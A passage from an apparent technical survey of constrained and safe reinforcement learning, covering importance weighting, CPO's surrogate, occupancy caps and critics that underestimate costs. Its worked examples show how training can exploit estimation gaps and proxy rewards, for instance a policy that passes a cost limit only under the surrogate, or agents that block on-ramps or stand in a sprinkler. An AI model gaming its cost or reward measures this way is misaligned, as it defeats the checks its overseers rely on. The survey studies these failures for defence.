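If the ten contexts are all further than r from one another, only the logged action is eligible in each. Every record then has a weight of 4, and the self-normalised estimate is 0.5, which is correct. (The ordinary estimator would read 2.) With a larger r, a policy could still take in one context an action logged only in its neighbour. The paper limits this by assuming that the policy changes gradually, by at most L per unit of distance. With |A| actions, the weights of the records within r of any logged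 context then add up to at least

1 − rL|A|.

For r = 0.1, L = 0.5 and four actions, the total weight is at least 0.8, which rules out complete avoidance. But a neighbourhood with 100 records should have a total weight of about 100, so a policy could remove more than 99 per cent of that weight and still satisfy the bound.

With little data, the rule excludes sensible actions that nobody has tried in nearby states. As the log grows, every action that μ sometimes takes becomes eligible everywhere, so the rule doesn't permanently exclude good policies. The true cost can still be high, since every eligible action may be harmful, but the estimate should then be high too.

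The clearest test uses a simulator of slow-growing brain tumours. Each month for 30 months, the policy gives either a full dose of chemotherapy or none. It gains points for shrinking the tumour and loses points for drug exposure. The behaviour policy followed a nine-month schedule 70 per cent of the time and otherwise chose at random. Training and validation each used 1,000 simulated patients. On the scale in the table, 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy found by learning directly in the simulator. The overestimate is the importance-weighted value on the validation data minus the true value. In the second version of the simulator, the policy sees everything that affects what happens next.

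| Method | True value | Overestimate | True value, full information | Overestimate, full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible actions | 95.9 ± 1.7 | −1.3 ± 1.9 | 89.5 ± 1.3 | 5.1 ± 2.0 |
| Variance penalty only | 77.3 ± 14.6 | 15.7 ± 14.3 | 63.3 ± 13.3 | 30.8 ± 12.6 |
| Threshold on μ | 77.0 ± 13.8 | 16.1 ± 13.6 | 69.2 ± 10.2 | 24.9 ± 9.7 |

Held-out validation data did not remove the overestimates. But each figure averages only five runs, and the standard errors are large, so the overestimate of 15.7 is barely one standard error from zero. The full-information version gives stronger evidence of overestimation, but in that version a cautious method based on learned predictions of future reward scored about 100 and beat the eligible-actions rule. The same method scored only 19.6 when some of the patient's condition was hidden.

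### Sepsis records without a known answer

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on hospital records of 14,971 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At each step a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and the reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise. On held-out patients, the policy trained with eligible actions had an estimated value of 92.3, compared with 90.2 for the one trained with the threshold and 86.9 for the one trained with the variance penalty alone. The doctors averaged 81.1.

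Nobody knows the true values, because no patient received treatment from these policies. All three policy estimates come from the self-normalised estimator, the one that avoidance distorts. To measure how much of the data supports each of them, the researchers used the effective sample size, usually defined as

(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

The effective sample size equals n if all weights are the same, and 1 if one record has all the weight. In the ten-record example it is 10²/20 = 5, because five records have equal weight and the other five have none. The researchers accepted only policies with an effective sample size of at least 200 on the validation data. On the 2,995 test patients it was 437 with eligible actions, 298 with the threshold and 289 with the variance penalty alone. Such a minimum excludes estimates that depend on a handful of patients, but a policy that drops the sickest tenth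 and weights everyone else equally would easily pass.

A more direct check is the weight on patients who died. On the training data this was 2.8 per cent of the total with eligible actions, 0.3 per cent with the variance penalty and 0.1 per cent with the threshold. The reward is always 0 or 100, so these shares imply training estimates of 97.2, 99.7 and 99.9, all well above the test estimates. The drop from training to test is about 5 points with eligible actions and 10 to 13 with the others, which is what one would expect if the rule reduced overfitting without ending it. A good policy would also put little weight on deaths that better treatment could prevent, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. But the doctors' average of 81.1 implies that about 19 per cent of the test patients died, and all three policies would have to save most of them for the training estimates to be right. (An appendix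 to the paper puts the share of low-reward cases above 60 per cent, which does not fit that average.)

The estimates also depend on how the researchers modelled the doctors. For their main results, they used the 100 most similar records to infer how likely the doctors were to choose each action. When they used a neural network instead, the figure for eligible actions fell from 92.3 to 86.4, and with a different network it was 88.8.

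### Weights with a pessimistic bias

Instead of restricting the policy, a developer can change the weights so that errors tend to make the policy look worse than it is. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, add a constant κ to the denominator:

w = π(a|s) / (μ(a|s) + κ).

However small μ is, the weight then can't exceed 1/κ. The change biases the estimate towards zero. For rewards between 0 and 1 this is pessimistic, but for costs it would make the policy look safer. A developer therefore has to apply the weights to the harm avoided, 1 − c, with costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

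Ĵ_κ = 1 − (1/n) Σ_i w_i (1 − c_i).

With this change, the paper's result for rewards becomes a limit on the estimation gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in a class of |Π| policies satisfies

J_C(π) − Ĵ_κ(π) ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / (2κn).

The limit holds for all the policies at once, so it also holds for whichever policy training selects.

On the ten records, the formula without κ gives −1 for the policy that always takes the logged action in harmless contexts. The paper recommends κ = √(ln(2|Π|/δ)/n), which is about 1.3 for a million policies and δ = 0.1. With that κ, the same policy's estimate is 0.68, the lowest any policy can get, so training can't push the estimate below the true cost of 0.5. With so few records, the estimate mostly reflects the bias. For a log of 100,000 records, a million policies, κ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.0084. This is tight if costs range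 from 0 to 1, but if they go up to 500, as for the delivery robot, the gap can be as large as 4.2, which is 42 times the robot's limit.

Earlier guarantees required μ to take every action with some minimum probability in every context. Gabbianelli and colleagues' guarantee requires only that the log cover the actions of a good policy reasonably well, because a weighted average of non-negative numbers can be far too high but never below zero, so only errors on the high side need a correction. In a letter-recognition experiment with some logging probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the new method worked for most values of κ, while the earlier one needed very careful tuning. The theory covers single decisions. An extension to infinite policy classes replaces ln|Π| with a measure of how far the learned distribution over policies moves from one fixed in advance.

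Later papers shrink large weights in different ways. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) compresses each weighted reward y to ln(1 + by)/b for some constant b. With b = 1, a value of 1 becomes 0.69 and a value of 100 becomes 4.6. The method's guarantee improves on that of the κ method and also requires the logged data to cover only the best policy's actions. According to *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025), that guarantee applies to a single batch and doesn't cover retraining on all past data when a new batch arrives. The paper extends the method to repeated batches. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) analyses several kinds of shrinkage together and finds that using a pessimistic objective matters more than the kind of shrinkage. The thesis also argues that with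 very many actions, the weighted objectives become so hard to optimise that optimisation replaces estimation as the main obstacle.

This kind of pessimism fails when the value of μ is wrong. If the log records a probability of 0.1 for an action whose true probability was 0.05, directly weighted costs come out at half their correct size, and training will favour actions with this error. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) presents an estimator designed for logs with such noisy probabilities and occasional extreme outcomes.

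### Weighting by state visits

For long trajectories, a product of action ratios is too variable to be useful. An alternative is to give each state and action a single ratio,

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a),

where d^π(s, a) is the discounted share of time in which the new policy is in s and takes a, and d^D(s, a) is that pair's share of the log. The true cost is then 1/(1 − γ) times the average of w(s, a) C(s, a) over the log. The difficulty is that nobody knows d^π, so the program has to infer the ratios.

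Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, optimise the ratios directly and derive the policy from them afterwards. The program looks for ratios that give a high reward, keep the weighted cost within the limit and stay fairly close to the log. They must also satisfy a flow condition, which says that the time spent in each state equals

(1 − γ) × (the chance of starting there) + γ × (the flow in from other states).

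This condition addresses the middle sum in Liu and colleagues' decomposition, because a policy can't reduce the weight of a starting state just by avoiding its logged action. When the condition is applied exactly to the ten records, with no later steps, every record gets a weight of 1 and the estimate is 0.5. In larger problems, a neural network enforces the condition only approximately.

The method assumes that every state and action has a positive probability of appearing in the log. If a state-action pair was never logged, it adds nothing to the estimate because the importance ratio has no recorded value to multiply.

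Even with full coverage, a finite log gives imperfect estimates, so Lee and colleagues compare an upper bound on the estimated cost with the limit. To find the bound, a second optimisation reweights the records to maximise the estimated cost, while keeping the reweighted log within a divergence ε of the original and preserving the flow condition. Suppose 10 per cent of the records have a cost of 1, the rest cost 0 and all ratios are 1. With ε = 0.01, the second optimisation can raise the share of costly records to about 14.5 per cent, so the program compares 0.145 with the limit instead of 0.1. If no record has a cost, though, the bound is 0 for every ε, because reweighting can't add costly records to the log.

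Lee and colleagues tested the upper bound on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. When the behaviour policy's cost was 0.09, staying close to the logged data helped considerably, even without the bound. When it was 0.11, staying close meant copying behaviour that broke the limit, and only the version with the bound generally met it. In simulated robot tasks, the version without the bound often broke the limit, and a larger ε made the policies more cautious.

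Later methods ignore the part of the gradient that passes through the next state when they learn the ratios, and they got higher rewards. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this change also makes the cost estimates invalid, because the flow condition no longer holds. In the version the paper analyses, the learned weights are ratios of action probabilities, π(a|s)/μ(a|s), instead of ratios of visits.

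Suppose the robot comes to a fork, and accidents happen on one branch, route B. A new policy that always turns onto B visits it 50 times as often as the old policy did. Once on B, it drives just as the old policy did, so the action ratio there is 1. The estimated cost is then the log's average of 0.01 per trip, while the true cost is 0.5. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a constrained method that used these weights completely failed to meet its cost limit.

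Kim and colleagues' fix, CORSDICE, keeps the learned action ratios and solves a second problem to find the ratio of state visits they would produce. Multiplying the two ratios gives a valid cost weight, and the method achieved state-of-the-art results on a standard set of offline constrained tasks. Kim and colleagues also offer a reason why methods that drop part of the gradient had earned more reward than the original approach. The original can set the weight of every action in a state to zero, even if the log contains that state. The policy then learns no behaviour for that state, which matters if an estimation error leads the agent there.

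## Estimates that keep the old policy's state distribution

The cost weights in the last section's final example were invalid because they omitted the ratio of state visits. Achiam and colleagues omit this ratio on purpose in constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO evaluates a new policy on the old policy's states, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on how close it keeps the two policies.

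### One substitution in an exact formula

The method starts from the cost advantage of an action, A(s, a). This is the expected further cost of taking a in s and then following the old policy, minus the expected further cost of following the old policy from s onwards. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, the performance difference lemma, which Achiam and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford, states that

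J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^π′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s, a).

If control passes from the old policy to the new one a step at a time, each handover changes the expected cost by the advantage of the new policy's action in the state the new policy has reached by then.

The lemma is exact for any two policies, but it needs d^π′, and the program has no data on the new policy's visits until it runs that policy. CPO therefore puts d^π in its place and requires

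J_C(π) + 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s, a) ≤ d.

The left-hand side is the surrogate. A trust region limits how far the policy can move in one update by requiring the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, averaged over the old policy's states, to be at most δ. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities, and it is zero when they are the same. After each update, the program runs the new policy, measures its cost and starts again.

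### Two rooms

Suppose a run has at most two decisions. In room 1 the agent either stops or enters room 2, where it takes either a safe action or a risky one with a cost of 1. The old policy enters room 2 with probability 0.01 and takes the risky action there with probability 0.01, so its true cost is 0.0001. A new policy always does both, so its true cost is 1. With so few steps, we can ignore discounting and count visits per run.

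Under the old policy, the expected cost from room 2 is 0.01. Entering the room therefore has an advantage of 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099, and the risky action has an advantage of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99.

| Term | Surrogate | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's cost | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Change of action in room 1 | 1 × 0.0099 = 0.0099 | 1 × 0.0099 = 0.0099 |
| Change of action in room 2 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 | 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 |
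| Total | 0.0199 | 1 |

The whole error is in the third row. The new policy is in room 2 on every run, but the surrogate weights that room by its old frequency of one run in 100. With a limit of 0.05, a policy with 20 times the permitted cost would pass under the surrogate. Choosing that policy would be gaming, because it would be rejected if training used the true cost.

Now let p be the old probability of entering, q the old probability of the risky action, and p′ and q′ the new ones. The estimation gap is

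p′q′ − [pq + (p′ − p)q + p(q′ − q)] = (p′ − p)(q′ − q).

The surrogate is therefore exact if the policy changes in only one room. It is too low when the agent both enters room 2 more often and takes the risky action more often there. If the agent always enters but never takes the risky action, the surrogate is too high, at 0.0099 against a true cost of 0. Small changes produce much smaller gaps, because the gap is the product of the two changes in probability. When both probabilities rise from 0.01 to 0.02, the true cost is 0.0004 and the surrogate is 0.0003.

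### What the trust region allows

CPO would not make the full change in one update. The average KL divergence between the two policies is ln 100, or about 4.6, and Achiam and colleagues set the limit δ to 0.01 in their experiments.

But the average gives room 2 only about 1 per cent of the weight, because the old policy rarely goes there. An update that changes the policy only in room 2 can raise the probability of the risky action from 1 per cent to about 36 per cent. An update that changes it only in room 1 can raise the probability of entering room 2 to just 2.7 per cent or so. An update can also change both. A policy that enters room 2 with probability 2.2 per cent and then takes the risky action with probability 20 per cent is still inside the trust region. Its true cost is 0.0044 and the surrogate is 0.0021, so the surrogate underestimates the cost by about half, although both amounts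 are tiny.

The problem is worse if the old policy enters room 2 on only one run in 10,000. The agent can then take the risky action every time it is in the room and still stay within the trust region, and there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 1,000 fresh runs will visit the room. Later updates could make the agent enter the room more often while the program relied on a learned prediction of the room's cost that no data had corrected.

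Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far a single update can exceed the limit:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The proof has three steps:

1. Counting states at their old frequency changes the estimate by at most ε/(1 − γ) times the total difference in visits, Σ_s |d^π′(s) − d^π(s)|.
2. That difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in action probabilities.
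3. A KL divergence of δ allows an average change of at most √(δ/2).

The second step shows that a limit on actions only weakly restricts visits. With γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ) is 198. Two visitation distributions can differ by at most 2 in total, so a 1 per cent change in actions allows an almost complete change of visits. Large changes do happen. For example, an agent that leaves a corridor with probability 1 per cent at each step and never returns spends about half of its discounted time outside, while an agent that always stays in the corridor spends none.

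With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows an excess of

0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001 × ε ≈ 1,400ε.

If a step costs at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε passes about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995, which raises the factor multiplying ε to about 5,600.

A program could instead subtract the worst-case error from its allowance before every update. Achiam and colleagues derive such a method but reject it because its steps would be too small. For a policy whose cost is 1 below the limit, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the KL divergence would have to stay below about 0.0000005, or 1/20,000 of the usual δ.

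The bound also covers only the error from the substitution. It assumes exact values for the old policy's cost and for every advantage, but CPO estimates the cost from sampled runs and the advantages with the help of a learned cost critic. CPO also cannot measure ε, because it is a maximum over all states, including those missing from the data. With the more complex robots, CPO took unsafe steps because one setting of the advantage estimator greatly exaggerated the effect of policy changes on cost.

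### CPO in practice

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In one, a simulated robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a narrower safe area. In the other, it collects apples and should avoid bombs. CPO brought the measured cost close to the limit and held it there. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training but often exceeded it earlier. For example, when a four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 updates, the cost jumped because the multiplier λ couldn't rise fast enough. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could reduce reward substantially.

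In all but one environment, however, CPO limited a modified cost in this comparison instead of the true one. To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost of each step by the predicted probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small neural network learned to make this prediction during training. They then compared the true cost with and without this cost shaping. Without it, CPO slightly exceeded the limit, and shaping removed almost all of the excess.

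But the margin depends on the old policy's behaviour. In the two-room example, a forecast learned from the old policy's runs is 0.01 in room 2 and 0.0001 in room 1. Adding this forecast raises the surrogate for the new policy only from 0.0199 to 0.03.

### Later versions of the method

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, observe that CPO tends to swing around the limit and overshoot it. They blame noisy advantage estimates and the fact that the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. Their method, C-TRPO, builds the constraint into the trust region by requiring

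average KL divergence + β × (barrier term) ≤ δ.

The barrier term grows as the surrogate cost approaches the limit and is infinite beyond it, so updates that raise cost become smaller near the limit. After a violation, the program works only on reducing cost until the policy's cost is 20 per cent below the limit.

C-TRPO's trust region would contain only safe policies if it used exact costs and started from a safe policy. But the exact barrier depends on the new policy's cost, which nobody knows before running that policy, so C-TRPO uses the same surrogate as CPO. For the two-room change with a limit of 0.05 and β = 1, the barrier term is only about 0.005, half of the usual δ, so the KL term, not the barrier, blocks the change.

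Milosevic and colleagues compared the methods by their strong violation totals, which count only the rounds over the limit. C-TRPO's total was lower than CPO's on six of eight simulated tasks. It was much lower for a four-legged robot (244 against 1,324) and the two-legged HalfCheetah (105 against 1,142), with almost the same reward. On a task in which a car must press buttons, it was slightly higher (6,300 against 6,067). C-TRPO also exceeded the limit by less when the researchers removed its recovery rule and gave that rule to CPO, so the barrier itself helps. Violations increased when they added noise to the cost predictions.

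Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, use a Lagrange multiplier but strengthen it during violations. Let g be the surrogate cost minus the limit, and let G be the size of its gradient, meaning how fast g changes as the network's parameters change. To a first approximation, the shortest way back to the limit is a parameter change of size g/G. When g is positive, CSPO in effect replaces λ with

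λ + αg/G²,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the violation to remove at once. For g = 2 and α = 0.3, the addition is 0.6 if G = 1 but only 0.006 if G = 10. The program thus pushes hard where the cost responds slowly to changes and gently where it responds fast.

The table compares the three methods on six of the nine tasks in the paper, all with a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives the average cost late in training, with the reward in brackets.

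| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 26.9 (22.6) | 24.8 (19.3) | 23.7 (23.8) |
| PointButton | 25.0 (7.0) | 28.9 (6.5) | 24.4 (10.2) |
| CarGoal | 27.4 (26.7) | 28.3 (23.1) | 24.0 (27.1) |
| CarButton | 33.3 (0.85) | 34.8 (0.65) | 23.4 (0.70) |
| Ant | 19.6 (3,056) | 18.0 (3,043) | 24.5 (3,232) |
| Hopper | 28.1 (1,639) | 23.2 (1,597) | 7.1 (1,692) |

CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, but on HalfCheetah its reward was 2,008, compared with 2,749 for C-TRPO, which also met the limit there. Because CSPO differs from CPO in several ways, a fairer test of the added term is to compare CSPO with the Lagrangian version of PPO, which is CSPO with α set to zero. That version exceeded the limit on four tasks, by 0.5 to 5.5. After a violation, it took 7.1 training rounds to recover on PointGoal and 14.0 on Ant, compared with 3.1 and 5.2 for CSPO. On Ant, however, the two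 methods had about the same number of violations.

CSPO mainly improves the response to violations that training has already detected. Its loss still uses trajectories from the old policy. Under a limit of 0.05, the extra term would stay at zero throughout the two-room change because the surrogate never reaches the limit. Belouadah and colleagues warn that CSPO needs accurate cost gradients, which are hard to get when costs are sparse.

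Changing the penalty does not avoid the substitution either. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) penalises small violations in proportion to their size and large ones in proportion to the square of their size. The method also uses the current policy's samples, because the new policy's state visits depend on that policy in too complex a way to optimise directly.

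### Capping the visits themselves

A developer can instead limit how often the agent visits each state. Choose a fixed reference policy, and require that no combination of state and action take up more than M times the share of time it has under that policy:

d^π(s, a) ≤ M × d^ref(s, a) for every s and a.

If costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by C(s, a) and adding up gives

J_C(π) ≤ M × J_C(ref).

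If the reference were the old policy from the two-room example and M were 10, the agent could take the risky action on at most one run in 1,000, so its cost could not exceed 0.001.

This argument holds even for costs that nobody records. If the reference policy sends the delivery robot down the camera-free route C on one trip in 1,000, a policy with M = 10 can use that route on at most one trip in 100, however dangerous it is. The policy behind the old log used route B on 2 per cent of trips. If that policy is the reference, M = 10 allows B on up to 20 per cent of trips. Using B that often has a cost of 0.1 and is the best policy under the original limit.

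The developer still has to know that the reference policy's accident rate is low. With M = 10, guaranteeing at most one accident in 5,000 trips requires a reference policy that has at most one in 50,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 150,000 trips without an accident. But the reference policy doesn't change during training, so training can't adapt to the test, and one successful test covers every later policy within the cap.

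The cap limits new behavior whether or not it is safe. If route C turned out to be fast and safe, the robot could still use it on only one trip in 100, and it could not use any route that the reference policy never took.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists Taylor's 2016 quantilizers among earlier proposals against reward hacking. A quantilizer applies the same kind of cap to a single choice. It picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the options the reference policy would produce, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy.

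### Penalties on visits and penalties on actions

In a long task nobody can check such a cap for every state. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise an average, the χ² divergence:

χ² = (average of d^π(s, a)/d^ref(s, a) over the new policy's visits) − 1.

The KL divergence between the two policies' visit distributions averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy spends nearly all its time on a state and action that it visits 10,000 times as often as the reference policy does, χ² is about 10,000 and the KL divergence is about 9.

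Their main theorem concerns a proxy reward, but it applies to costs with the signs reversed. Let r be the correlation between the estimated and true cost of the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If we measure each cost in its own standard deviations under that policy, then

fall in true cost ≥ (1/r) × [fall in estimated cost − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Suppose r is 0.8 and the estimated cost falls by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true cost must fall by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true cost may have risen. The theorem also requires that the new policy visit only what the reference policy also visits.

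Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee. In their simulation of blood-glucose control, the proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

The two kinds of penalty were compared in several simulations. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and without a penalty the controlled cars learn to block motorway on-ramps so that motorway traffic moves faster. In the tomato-watering grid, the agent can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

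| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on visits (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

The penalty on visits did better in all four, and in the glucose simulation the penalty on actions produced no improvement over the reference policy. But the table shows each method at its best penalty strength, chosen using the true reward, which a developer would not have. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires r. The program also has to estimate the visit ratio from samples, using a neural network trained to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, so this method too depends on a learned estimate.

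A language model that answers single prompts does not influence which prompts arrive, so penalties on visits and on actions are equivalent, and CPO's substitution causes no error. (Estimates of the KL divergence from sampled text have other problems.) The two penalties differ when a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because its earlier actions then affect its later inputs.

A penalty on visits gives up more reward when the best policy is further from the reference policy. In the glucose and traffic simulations, the χ² penalty kept about 85 per cent of the improvement over the reference policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulation it kept 11 per cent, and the best variant, which penalised the KL divergence between the distributions of states visited, kept 21 per cent.

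## Learned cost predictions that are too low where data are thin

CPO's surrogate is only as accurate as its cost advantages, which come partly from a cost critic. Off-policy methods usually also set λ from the critic's predictions. Some of those predictions are too low, and training can favour a policy because the critic underestimates its cost.

### How one error spreads

The critic is a neural network, Q(s, a), that estimates the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards. The program trains it by bootstrapping, which means that the training targets contain the network's own predictions. For each recorded step with cost C and next state s′, the program picks the action a′ that the current policy would take in s′ and moves Q(s, a) towards

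target = C + γ Q(s′, a′).

In the Bellman update, only the cost C is measured. If the prediction Q(s′, a′) is too low, Q(s, a) becomes too low by almost as much, and so does the prediction for the state before s.

Meanwhile, the program changes the policy to raise predicted reward minus λ times Q. The action a′ is therefore likely to be one with a low predicted cost. Even if the critic's errors average zero over all actions, they average less than zero over the chosen ones, for the same reason that the lower of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. In symbols,

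E[ min_a (Q(s, a) + noise) ] ≤ min_a Q(s, a).

Suppose a robot passes through ten states in a row, with two actions in each. Both actions bring the same reward and lead to the same next state, and the last state ends in an expected cost of 5. Each prediction has its own error of +0.4 or −0.4 with equal chance. Choosing the action with the lower prediction gives an average error of −0.2. One state earlier, the targets already contain that error, and the choice there adds another −0.2. After ten choices the average error is

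−0.2 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) ≈ −1.9.

The true discounted cost from the first state is 5 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 4.6, so the estimate averages about 2.7. If the limit is 3, λ falls when it should rise, and training allows the next policy more cost for the same reward.

If λ reaches zero, the policy ignores predicted costs, so it no longer favors predictions that are too low, and the estimate rises back to about 4.6. That raises λ again, the policy goes back to favoring low predictions, and the estimate drops below the limit. In this example λ hovers near zero, so the robot would never give up much reward for a safer road.

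### Actions that the data do not contain

Extrapolation can make predictions too low even when the data contain no noise. Suppose a delivery robot's log contains only trips on route A, all with a cost of 0. A network that outputs 0 for every input fits this log perfectly, but it also predicts 0 for route B, where the true cost is 0.5. More trips on route A would not change that prediction.

An agent that can still act may eventually correct this error, because the low prediction leads it to take route B, where it has accidents. At one accident in 1,000 trips, the correction is slow and requires real accidents. An agent that learns from a fixed log never gets this correction. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* that agents trained naively on such logs often exploit gaps in the data, where value estimates are too optimistic.

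More data would reduce noise, but a remedy for missing actions has to bring in information from somewhere else, or assume the worst.

### What the measurements found

Wu and colleagues measured the error in the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, which combines the off-policy algorithm SAC with a Lagrange multiplier. They ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared it with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

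On-policy methods can also underestimate costs, even though they learn from fresh data. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested CPO and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They compared predicted costs with averages over 1,000 episodes of the current policy, and the predictions were consistently too low during training in several environments.

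This is good evidence that fresh data do not guarantee an accurate critic, but the cause is less clear. Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to the policy favoring actions whose costs the critic underestimates, but their argument applies to critics that score individual actions. The agents they tested use a critic V(s), which scores only states and learns from sampled costs, so the policy can't search its outputs for an action with a low predicted cost. Slow learning could also explain part of the gap, because a network whose outputs start near zero underestimates positive costs until it has trained enough.

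The size of the gap also doesn't determine how much harm it does. These methods compute an action's advantage from terms of the form

C + γV(s′) − V(s).

If V is too low by 10 in every state and γ = 0.99, every such term is 0.1 too high, so the ranking of actions doesn't change. If V is too low by 10 only in the state that a dangerous action leads to, that action's term is 9.9 too low. An average gap can't distinguish these cases.

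On-policy methods such as CPO and the PID Lagrangian method have one protection, which is that they compare the limit with costs from new episodes. A critic that predicts costs too low can still steer the policy badly, but the resulting violations show up in those costs. In the usual off-policy loop, the same low prediction both steers the policy badly and hides the violations.

### An upper bound from several critics

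Wu and colleagues' remedy, CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), trains four to six cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. It replaces the predicted cost with

U = mean of the predictions + k × their standard deviation,

both when it updates the policy and when it sets λ. If four critics predict 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.71. With k = 0.5, which Wu and colleagues used on nearly all tasks, U is about 3.35. An action for which all four predict 3 keeps an estimate of 3, so the policy has a reason to prefer actions on which the critics agree.

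The bound makes some safe policies look unsafe, which can reduce reward. CAL counters this by keeping the policy close to the limit, so that data accumulate there and the critics' predictions converge. In the policy update it replaces λ with

λ + ρ(U − d), or zero if that is negative,

where U is now an average over sampled states and ρ is a fixed positive number. With λ = 5, ρ = 10 and a limit of 10, the effective price is 8 when U is 10.3 and 2 when U is 9.7. The price therefore responds at once when the policy crosses the limit in either direction, while λ itself changes slowly. Wu and colleagues prove that for large enough ρ, the policy and λ settle down once they are near a locally optimal policy.

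On Safety Gym tasks and simulated robots with speed limits, CAL matched the reward of good on-policy methods with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. With k = 0, violations rose considerably, and on two Safety Gym tasks the agent never learned to meet the limit. Without the extra term in the penalty weight, cost and reward fluctuated widely.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. The policy placed bids, had to meet each advertiser's target for return on investment, and could change only once a week. In the last two of four weeks, CAL brought in at least twice the payments of any competing method. It still missed advertisers' targets 18.2 and 17.3 per cent of the time in those weeks, compared with 20.9 and 19.5 per cent for the next best method.

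### When all the critics are wrong together

This bound, like the plant-watering robot's caution, depends on disagreement among the models. If the log contains only route A, every critic can learn to output 0 everywhere, and U is then 0 for route B whatever the value of k. Training the policy to minimise U also favours actions for which the critics agree on a cost that is too low.

Wu and colleagues report a milder case. On a Safety Gym task in which a robot presses buttons, U was not an overestimate early in training, which they attribute to the rarity of costs. This problem doesn't arise with their running robots, because the cost there is the robot's speed and every step provides information about it. Li and Kooij warn of a related weakness in their own critics, which learn from shared targets and so may make similar predictions for unfamiliar inputs.

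*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) shows what a guarantee would require. Its method, SOOPER, learns a model of how the world responds to actions and adds a penalty to each predicted cost, proportional to the model's uncertainty. It also starts with a policy already known to be safe. Before each action, SOOPER adds the episode's cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking that action and then following the safe policy. If the total reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, an action with a predicted further cost of 4.5 triggers the switch, but one with 3.5 is allowed.

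Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this rule keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that the true behaviour of the world lies within the model's uncertainty range for every state and action. A developer can test and adjust calibration where data exist, but route B in the example has none, so the assumption there has to rest on other knowledge of the road.

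### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), raises the critic's targets near places where the agent has already incurred a cost. The program stores those states in a compressed form and compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. A neighbour at distance l has a similarity of

0.001 / (l² + 0.001),

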